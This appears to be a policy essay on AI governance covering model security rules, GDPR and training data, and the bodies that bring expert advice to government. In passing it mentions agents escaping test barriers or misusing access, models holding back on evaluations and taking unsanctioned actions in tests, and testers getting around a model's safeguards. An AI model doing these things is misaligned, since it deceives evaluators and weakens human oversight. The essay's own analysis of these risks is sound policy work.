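The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November to coordinate cases against people who misuse AI. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it focuses particularly on foreign states and criminal organisations. Prosecution may deter some thieves, but it comes after the theft, and prosecutors usually can't arrest foreign spies.

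### The European Union's security duties

The European Union put its security requirements into a public law, the AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to give the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", which directly covers theft.

The word "adequate" leaves much undefined. A voluntary code of practice fills in some of it by having developers state which attackers they mean to keep out, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. A developer also has to prepare for foreign intelligence services, probably the most capable thieves, only if it expects them to attack. It no longer has to guard a model's weights if it chooses to publish them.

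The European Commission gained its powers to enforce these duties in August 2026 and requested information about security that month. A formal request under the Act must state its legal basis and purpose, and the Commission can fine a company that gives misleading answers. A request doesn't mean that the company has done anything wrong, but it gives officials more information than the developer has made public. The company also knows what officials want and why, which Anthropic did not know in June.

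| | Review under Order 14409 | US export controls of June 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Nobody | Anthropic | Every developer of a model with systemic risk on the EU market |
| What the public can read | The order, but not the framework | Anthropic's account of the letter | The law and the code of practice |
| What it does about theft | Protects models while the government holds them | Nothing directly | Requires developers to protect models and infrastructure |
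| What the government can do about a refusal | Nothing under the order | Impose penalties under export law | Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict the model |

The American approach was faster and gave officials access to models before release. The European one is fairer to companies and easier for outsiders to criticise, but a lawful request for documents may take longer than a theft. Neither has yet been shown to make theft less likely, and a successful theft may stay secret for years.

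### Is security the easiest place to start?

Supporters of starting with security argue that governments can act before deciding who is right about AI, because good protection is useful whatever one believes. People who fear a catastrophe want to keep dangerous models away from reckless people, and those who think AI is an ordinary technology still don't want a foreign competitor to steal it.

The case for acting early is convincing for measures that simply make systems harder to break into. A patched hospital network is also safer from human hackers, so the money spent on it is not wasted if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear. Guarding a model's weights also leaves the developer free to publish them later.

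The agreement ends once a government decides who may use a model. Restricting a model that is good at finding security flaws keeps it from some attackers, but also from defenders who are not on the list of partners. People who want developers to publish weights, so that researchers and poorer countries can use them freely, will object that strict security may strengthen a few large companies.

Security also covers only part of the control problem. Strong barriers around a test can stop an agent from getting out as well as a thief from getting in, and better barriers might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't stop an agent from misusing access its owner gave it. A government that starts with security still has to fund research on control, and should not assume that a well-guarded model will behave well.

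### Secrecy and pressure

The government needs to keep its test of hacking skills secret. If it published the test, developers could tune their models to it, and attackers would learn which flaws officials worry about. These risks don't justify hiding the whole process. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the test but sees none for hiding how the programme works.

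Secrecy also means that fewer people can point out mistakes. Matt Blaze could expose the flaw in the Clipper chip because he had one to examine, but academics cannot examine a framework that only invited companies have seen. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Companies at the briefing could comment on the draft, which gave the largest developers more say than independent researchers. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) adds that firms left out of the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know little about. The government's testing centre has also stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

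A voluntary review can put pressure on developers when officials also hold a strong power that they can use without explanation. The ban on licensing in Order 14409 applies only to the section on model releases, and the order leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact. A developer deciding whether to hand over a model in July would have known what had happened to Anthropic in June. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result was "de facto licensing".

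Anthropic has particular reason to worry. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court, which had called the company too unreliable for military work because its views on safety might lead it to withdraw its models. An appeals judge said that a memo by Emil Michael had accused Anthropic of bad intent, but that there was no evidence of malice, according to another issue of Axios' *AI+ Government*. Michael is now building the system through which Anthropic and its competitors would report their failures. A company that fears punishment will report as little as it can, though nothing made public shows that officials used the June controls to punish Anthropic.

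Congress could reduce this risk by sending breach reports to an office that does not buy AI or negotiate with its makers, and by limiting how other agencies may use the reports. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a law could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give the company their evidence within days and let independent experts with security clearances check it.

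## What has early engagement on privacy produced?

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, European officials already had a privacy law they could use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which built on a 1995 directive, had applied across the European Union since May 2018. Its drafters were thinking mainly of databases and online tracking, so its record with AI shows how well a broad, early law works for a technology they didn't have in mind.

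*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) outlines how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) works. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, including online identifiers. A company needs one of six legal grounds to process such data, and consent is one of them. People can ask a company to show, correct or delete the data it holds about them. National data-protection authorities enforce the law and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

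### Four principles that model training strains

| Principle | What it requires | Why training strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Companies state why they collect data and do not reuse them in incompatible ways | People posted online for their own reasons, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose |
| Lawful basis | Every use of personal data needs a legal ground | A developer cannot ask millions of strangers for consent |
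| Accuracy | Companies keep data correct and fix errors | A model produces likely wording, which may be false about a real person |
| Erasure | Companies delete a person's data on request in certain circumstances | A trained model has no separate record of that person |

Consent has to be a clear, informed act, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Developers that copy, or "scrape", text from the web usually have no contact with the people who wrote it. So they rely mostly on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons are good enough and people's rights do not outweigh them.

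EU law is stricter about sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or political opinions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it does so, the stricter rules apply to all of it, even if only one item is sensitive. Read literally, the ruling would forbid most large scrapes of the web unless one of a few exceptions applied.

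### Erasing one person's data

Suppose that in 2015 a woman called Marta wrote about her treatment for depression on a public forum, under her full name. In 2024 a developer scraped the forum and trained a model on it. In 2026 Marta asks the developer to erase her data.

The developer can search its training data for her name and delete the post, which keeps it out of the next model. But the current model has already learned from the post, and whatever it retained is spread across billions of numbers that also encode everything else it learned. The model may be able to repeat the post if many sites had copied it, but may retain almost nothing if it appeared only once.

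The developer has three ways to deal with the current model, and each has a drawback:

1. It can filter the model's answers so that users never see Marta's name together with her illness. The information may still be in the model, and a copied model can run without the filter.
2. It can train the model further to forget her, which researchers call unlearning. As with dangerous capabilities, tests cannot prove that the information is gone.
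3. It can train a new model without the post. This works, but if training costs $100 million and 500 people a year win such requests, retraining once a year costs $200,000 per person, and Marta may wait months.

Marta must also show that she has a right to erasure. She could argue that the developer had no lawful ground for using her post, or she could object, and the developer would then have to show compelling reasons to continue. Even if she won, other people's copies of published weights would remain unchanged.

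### Italy restricts ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal ground for training on that data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT gave false answers about real people. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, and the Garante listed the changes it wanted OpenAI to make by the end of April.

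Service resumed on 28 April. By then OpenAI had:

- published a notice explaining which personal data it used for training;
- given people in Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form to object to the use of their data for training;
- let people ask it to delete false information about them, while saying that it could not yet correct the errors;
- asked users in Italy to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's permission.

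A general law written before ChatGPT had thus changed the product within a month, and several of the changes also helped people outside Italy. Some were weak. For example, a child can easily click a button that says he is 18. The restriction also did not settle whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training the model.

The Garante took until November 2024 to answer that question and announced its decision on 20 December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training without first identifying an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform users properly. OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

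OpenAI challenged the decision in court. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The annulment covered both the fine and the campaign, according to Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), the law firm's announcement of its client's victory.

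PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* explains that the ruling rests almost entirely on procedure. The court did not find that OpenAI had obeyed the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with offices in the EU deals mainly with the authority in the country where its main EU office is located. OpenAI had no EU office when the Garante stepped in, but it set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the Garante reached its decision. The court held that the Garante had therefore lost jurisdiction.

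The one-stop shop sensibly spares companies from answering to some 30 authorities at once. But on this court's reading, a company already under investigation can change its regulator by opening an office. Johnson had noted that companies may choose a country whose authority they expect to be weaker. The Italian case also shows that a temporary restriction can get results from a company that wants its customers back, whereas a fine depends on a long investigation that can fail for reasons unrelated to privacy.

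### Opinion 28/2024

By 2024 the national authorities still had no common position on AI training, so the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, for one. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) came out in the same week as the Italian fine, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer would benefit greatly if a trained model counted as anonymous. The EDPB refused to treat every model that way. It advises authorities to accept the claim only if two things are very unlikely:

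- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, even by accident.

Authorities have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They should look at the developer's records of what it collected, what it removed and how well the model resisted attacks. A model built to reproduce someone's personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never pass.

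The opinion calls the acceptable likelihood "insignificant" but gives no figure. Developers will find it hard to prove they meet this standard because checking what a model has memorised is difficult. Proof is even harder for a developer that publishes its weights, since attackers can then study the model directly. Most developers would therefore be unwise to count on their models being considered anonymous.

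They can still argue that they have a legitimate interest in training. The opinion sets out three steps:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to help users can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary, so the developer may not use personal data if a less intrusive method would do.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

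The third step depends largely on what people could reasonably expect, given whether they made the data public, what privacy settings the website offered and whether they know the data are online. If the balance goes against the developer, extra safeguards may change the result. The developer could replace real names with invented ones, skip websites that refuse scraping, or wait between collecting the data and training on them so that people have time to object. The wait would have helped Marta only if she had known about the scrape, but replacing her name would have protected her without her having to do anything.

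If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine it, restrict its processing or order it to delete some of the data. Where that is not enough, the authority can order deletion of the whole dataset or of the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. The opinion then considers three situations:

| What happens after the unlawful training | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The developer runs a model that still contains personal data | The authority decides case by case, and the unlawful training may make the later use unlawful too |
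| Another company runs such a model | That company must have made an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully |
| The developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach does not affect its use |

The last rule gives developers a good reason to remove personal data. It also lets a developer keep most of what it gained by breaking the law, unless the authority punishes it for the original training.

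The opinion was useful to developers, who until then had to guess how up to 30 authorities would interpret the same rules. But it does not analyse sensitive data, or whether training is compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data. These are two of the hardest problems the GDPR poses for training.

### The EU reconsiders

The European Commission has proposed settling part of this by amending the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, includes a new article under which companies may treat the processing they need to develop and operate AI as a legitimate interest. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* follows the proposed article through negotiations in the Council. The member states kept it in February 2026, moved it in May to the explanatory preamble, which has less legal force, and restored it as a binding article in September. On 21 October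 the Council adopted its negotiating position with the article included.

People disagree about how much the article would change. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the campaign group noyb says the article would make processing for AI generally lawful and presume that a company's interest overrides people's rights. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner and lawyer, called it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. European Law Blog is also critical but more measured. It notes that the three-step test would remain, but its concern is that legislators would decide in advance something each company should have to prove.

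The second reading fits the Council's text better. The EDPB already accepts that developing an AI model can be a legitimate interest, so the article would add little at the first step. It would matter much more if courts took it as a hint about the third step, which weighs people's rights against the developer's interest.

The Council also wants an exception that would allow the use of sensitive data in AI development, with added safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The exception could remove the problem that the Court of Justice's ruling creates for large scrapes.

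None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the Council will start once Parliament has its own position. Until Parliament and the Council agree, the current GDPR applies to AI, whereas the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

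### What the GDPR has cost and achieved

Critics of early regulation often cite the GDPR as proof that such rules slow innovation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter until late 2017, and about 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

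The apps that left had few users, so the fall in new apps was probably the greater loss. Apps launched after the GDPR took effect in May 2018 together had 45.3% less use, relative to the size of the market, than earlier generations had at the same age. The drop in use was almost as large as the fall in new apps, which suggests that the missing apps would have been about as popular as the rest and that developers could not predict which would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps, not counting privacy benefits they fail to notice.

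They also found modest gains in privacy. The share of new apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50% to about 44%. Part of the fall continued an earlier trend.

A study like this needs a comparison group that the law did not affect, and Janßen and colleagues say they could not find one. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did 37.7% to 50% of apps by developers in six distant countries, including Japan and India. They take this as a sign that the GDPR had effects far beyond Europe. A reply, *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps* (2022), offers another explanation. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time, wherever their developers lived, and Apple's store saw no comparable drop in its total number of apps.

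This objection is strong against the figures on departures but weaker against those on new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no effect. The GDPR probably discouraged new apps, though without a comparison group nobody can say exactly how much.

*Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) studied 1,084 online firms that used Adobe's software to measure their traffic. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, recorded page views and revenue from EU users both fell by 12%. Part of the fall was a real loss of traffic and revenue, and the rest occurred because the software recorded less data under the law.

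In his wider review, Johnson finds that most studies report harm to firms. Investors put less money into technology start-ups, smaller firms suffered more than large ones, and the market for web data services became more concentrated. Websites used fewer outside data services, but only for a short time. He also finds some objective reductions in data collection, and no apparent effect on how much content websites provide. Economists can measure lost revenue much more easily than the value of information that stayed private, which partly explains why the studies report more harms than benefits.

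These studies provide little evidence about advanced AI. Their data come mostly from websites and apps in the years around 2018, when the main expenses included consent forms and legal advice. An AI developer faces different expenses, such as filtering its training data or retraining a model. The finding about new apps may apply to small AI firms, if they too cannot predict which products will succeed. But it cannot explain why the leading AI companies are mostly American, because those companies also had far more money and computing power. None of these studies can show whether a privacy law written after ChatGPT would have been better.

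### The United States without a general law

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Federal laws cover particular kinds of data, such as medical records and information about young children, and about 20 states have broader laws. These laws would probably not help Marta much. California's, for example, excludes much of the information that people have made public themselves, which would include her forum post.

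The US government still has some power over training data. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it used the ban against Everalbum, a photo-storage company it accused of misleading users about face recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required the company to delete the models it had built with the photos. The Garante's order against OpenAI did not require the company to delete its models.

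The American ban and the GDPR both apply to AI because they set broad principles for how companies should treat people, whatever the technology. Neither depends on a number that can go out of date, such as a compute threshold. But the American ban works best when a company has broken a promise, and a developer that scraped a stranger's posts made no promise to her. The GDPR gives her rights even against a company she has never dealt with.

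Because the GDPR is broad, somebody has to work out what it means for each new technology, and the authorities took more than two years to do this for ChatGPT. Meanwhile, developers kept training models, and the remedies became harder to use. A government that adopts broad principles early therefore also needs a regulator that can interpret them quickly, before companies build products around their own interpretations. In Marta's case, following a clear rule in 2023 to remove names from scraped health forums would have been far easier than anything the developer can do for her in 2026.

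## By what routes does expert advice reach a government?

A regulator can interpret a broad law quickly only if it can call on experts who understand the technology. Some governments employ these experts, some appoint them to panels, and some have them write assessments or draft the rules. Legislators also question experts at hearings or take them on as temporary staff. The value of the advice depends largely on what the experts are allowed to see and whether anyone has to respond to them.

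### Technical staff inside the state

In 1972 the US Congress created its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, chose its director and approved its studies. Congressional committees had requested most of these studies. For each one, the staff assembled a panel of outside experts and representatives of affected groups to criticise the drafts. Some staff could also read classified material for studies on military topics. The office published about 750 reports, which usually set out several options and their likely effects without recommending one, and committees did not have to respond to them.

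Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. Republicans had won both chambers the previous November after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and the office, which cost about $22 million a year, had few defenders among voters. Critics said that its studies, which often took two years, came too late to inform votes and repeated work that other agencies could do. Some Republicans also resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile-defence plans. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) blames Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, and wants Congress to rebuild the office.

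Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it again. Its politically balanced board stopped either party from controlling the reports but could not protect the budget, and a revived office would be just as vulnerable to cuts. It would also have to answer some questions within weeks, which the old office rarely did.

Britain brought its experts into the executive branch. In the spring of 2023 the government announced a taskforce on advanced AI, and in June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, which probably helped him recruit researchers and get companies to cooperate. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. Its staff can tell ministers what they find in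 an unreleased model, although neither the ministers nor the developer has to act on the findings.

The institute's findings also reach other governments. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that US Senator Ben Ray Luján cited its tests in a September letter to Senate leaders. In those tests, advanced models took unsanctioned actions involving real people and organisations.

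The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Biden administration launched it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A draft bill that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte published in June 2026 would authorise it and allow it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Without such a law, a commerce secretary can redirect or close the centre much more easily than Congress could close the OTA.

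### How a government tests a model

A test of an unreleased model usually goes through six stages:

1. **Agreement.** The institute and the developer agree on which models the institute will see, how early it will see them and how it will protect trade secrets. In Britain and the United States, developers sign by choice.
2. **Access.** The developer keeps the weights and lets the testers send prompts to a nearly finished version. The testers may also ask for a version with some safeguards switched off, to learn what the model could do if someone got round them.
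3. **Choice of tasks.** The staff decide which harms to look for and write tasks that would reveal them, such as breaking into a practice network. Government specialists can draw on secret knowledge of weapons or hacking that a developer lacks.
4. **Testing.** The staff run each task many times, improve the model's instructions and tools, and compare its results with those of earlier models and human experts.
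5. **Private report.** The developer sees the results first. It can point out errors and may repair a weakness before release.
6. **Publication.** The institute publishes a summary, or the developer includes one in its own report on the model. They leave out details that would help an attacker.

Test results can misstate what a model can do. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks in the first week, and 22 after the testers give it better tools. The second figure is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do, but another week's work might have raised it again. A test of this kind therefore shows only the least a model can do. Forty tasks is also a small sample, so a model that would solve 55% of all such tasks could easily score anywhere between 40% and 70% on these by chance. And if the model recognises the test and holds back, its score will be too low.

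In November 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which testers got around its safeguards in most attempts. The results were useful to Anthropic, but the model had already been on sale for four weeks when the public could read them.

An institute that depends on voluntary access also has a reason to soften its criticism. If it publishes harsh findings, the developer may give it less time with the next model. Publication is the stage most easily lost, as happened when the American centre decided to stop publishing its research. Without publication, outsiders have to rely on whatever the developer chooses to report about the government's tests.

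### Standing panels

The European Union has given outside experts a role in enforcing its AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of a 60-person Scientific Panel on 1 June, ten months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on systemic risks, the classification of models, evaluation methods, and the supervision of products sold across borders.

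The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. The Commission chooses the members after an open call, for renewable two-year terms. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. At least four-fifths of them must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

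The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a specific risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. The Commission may also respond by designating the model as one with systemic risk, which gives the developer extra duties, but it does not have to act on an alert.

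An alert needs a simple majority, which means 31 votes if all 60 places are filled. Getting the evidence may be harder. The rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, needs the support of a third of the panel to request a developer's internal documents. The AI Office can still refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or puts confidentiality at risk. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, can read the documents. This protects trade secrets, but the other members may have to vote on an alert without seeing the documents behind it and trust their colleagues' reading of them.

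The payment rules also favour the Commission's priorities. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but they are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested. An expert who suspects a danger the office has overlooked must investigate it without pay.

The Commission appointed a separate Advisory Forum on the same day. The Brussels Times reports that its members come from universities, civil society and industry, including small companies, and that the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent roles. The forum advises on wider matters, such as technical standards and the difficulties of applying the Act, but cannot issue alerts. Keeping the two bodies separate is sensible because companies know a lot about these difficulties but should not help decide whether their own models are dangerous.

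Britain is piloting a smaller panel on AI in public services. Such a panel is most useful if departments consult it before they buy a system. The British panel does not supervise the companies that build advanced models.

### International assessments

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for the report.

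The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The chair appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on scope and text. An advisory panel of government nominees comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Government delegates to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. This makes it hard for a government to disown the findings, but delegates can also hold out for softer wording. Bengio's writers avoid that bargaining, but no government has formally accepted what they write.

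The nominees can still bring the report to their governments. They agree to promote its findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Some are well placed to do so, such as Canada's nominee, Mona Nemer, who is the government's chief science adviser.

The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues had more than 30 writers. They included Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, who have disagreed in print about how much evidence regulation needs. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and about 30 civil-society organisations reviewed a draft. The writers considered their comments but did not have to accept them. Because the writers synthesised existing research, they could say little about any danger that developers had not disclosed.

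The report makes no policy recommendations, and the rules for the first edition forbade them. This makes it easier for governments to take part, because the United States, China and the EU disagree about regulation and none would readily help produce a report that might condemn its own laws. The writers would also have found it difficult to agree on recommendations. Casper and Kapoor can both accept a finding that safety tests are unreliable, but one may see it as a reason to require record-keeping and the other as a reason to invest in resilience. The choice depends partly on costs and values that a review of the science cannot settle.

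The drawback of neutrality is that a minister who finishes the report still has to ask someone else what to do. Neutrality is also never complete, because governments tend to work on the problems that their scientific advisers describe. The 2026 edition, for example, left out both bias and privacy.

The UN's panel has a broader remit and a more political origin. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) established it in August 2025 with 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year and can add shorter briefs. Its remit excludes military AI, which is a serious limit because the US government handles much of its work on advanced AI through security agencies.

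According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. UN staff support the panel, but the UN does not review or approve its findings.

Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the UN approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and objected that the selection had not been transparent. Ukraine abstained because one of the members was Russian. Two Americans sit on the panel, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has rejected a body that is supposed to advise it. The panel presents its findings at the yearly Global Dialogue, where governments don't have to reply and can't make rules.

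The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works quickly for a UN body. Its members elected their co-chairs on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel says its next annual report is due for the Dialogue in May 2027.

The panel has also found it hard to avoid prescribing policy. Its argument against banning all minors from chatbots, for example, is close to a recommendation. A government that wants to protect children probably gets more from a reasoned opinion than from a list of a ban's effects, provided the panel explains which parts of the opinion rest on evidence.

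### Rules drafted under expert chairs

California's working group offered principles and left legislators to turn them into a law. The EU went further and had experts write its code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to lead four working groups. The work began in September 2024, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and national governments took part. The chairs published three drafts, collecting written comments and holding meetings after each one. They published the final code in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Participants did not vote, so the chairs decided which comments to accept.

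The final code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is limited to models with systemic risk. The Commission and the member states then judged the code adequate. A developer that signs can show that it meets its duties under the Act by following the code, while one that refuses has to show this another way. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still had to obey the Act.

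Few expert advisers have had so direct an effect on what companies must do. The chairs' wording determines, for example, when a developer has to prepare for attacks by foreign intelligence services. This influence also makes the process easier to criticise than an advisory report. Nobody elected the chairs, and model developers had their own workshops with them, which gave companies more chance to argue over details than most other participants had. The drafts were public, however, so critics could see what had changed between versions. The chairs had no right to inspect a model or a company's records, so they depended on developers to tell them about current practice.

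Bengio chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, so the code is not fully independent of the two international assessments either.

### Temporary commissions

In the autumn of 2026, several people proposed a new body to help the US Congress catch up. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. Its members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public-interest groups and independent experts. They would answer four questions:

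- What should the federal government do, and what abilities does it need to build?
- What are the responsibilities of those who develop and deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should companies, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird relies on two precedents. After the Cold War, a commission proposed that the intelligence agencies turn to new threats such as terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a task force of the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, worked out within six months how agencies could share information while protecting civil liberties. Agencies began to adopt its ideas, the official 9/11 Commission took them up over the next 20 months, and Congress then made them law.

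The first precedent is less encouraging than Baird suggests. Even if that commission recognised the danger of terrorism years before most Americans did, its advice did not prepare the agencies well enough to prevent the attacks. The second body succeeded after a catastrophe had made Congress eager to act. It began as a private project, so a foundation could start similar work on AI without waiting for a vote.

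A closer comparison is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its 15 members, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published their final report in March 2021. Before then, they sent Congress interim recommendations, and legislators put some of these into the annual defence bill. A new commission could do the same, but Schmidt's commission also shows the difficulty of choosing members, since the people who know most about AI often have money invested in it.

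Other proposals would leave the work to legislators. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a bipartisan Senate select committee on 9 September, and Luján asked for one on 24 September. Keith reports that Luján's committee would hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the existing committees without replacing them. Luján argued that AI crosses the boundaries between many committees, and that working groups cannot build up expertise or supervise an industry for years. He also warned Congress against assuming that every alarming prediction will come true.

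WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal in November and that Senator Chris Van Hollen favoured a joint committee of both chambers. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also supports a joint committee, mainly because of the danger from AI systems that automate AI research. Baird is a senior fellow at the Center.

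Congress tried something like this in 2023, when Senate leaders formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. The group also argued that AI did not fit within any one committee, and it brought in leading experts. Its 2024 report recommended at least $32 billion in spending. Hickenlooper now says there is "a perception that we haven't done anything". Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that past working groups and new committees produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps.

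The existing committees were a bigger obstacle than a shortage of advice. They control most of the bills, and their leaders have reason to resist a rival committee. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House were also lobbying against a select panel there. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer had not said whether he supported a joint committee.

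One advantage of Baird's commission is that the committee leaders would sit on it. They would hear the same evidence as the outside experts and could take an agreed proposal straight to their committees. But if they disagreed about regulation at the start, six months might not be long enough to resolve the disagreement.

### Hearings, public comments and fellowships

A hearing is the quickest way for a legislator to question an expert in public. The committee's leaders choose the witnesses but usually let the other party pick some. Witnesses can share only what they know or what their employers let them disclose, unless the committee issues a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats gain subpoena power in both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

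Hearings tend to cover too much. The Associated Press article *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a less formal version, a roundtable that a House subcommittee held in April with AI executives and academics. In a single session, members asked about chatbots handling government data, sexual images of real people, the war with Iran, energy use, the possible destruction of humanity, and how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Such a meeting can show legislators that a subject matters, but it is a poor way to work out how a law should define an incident.

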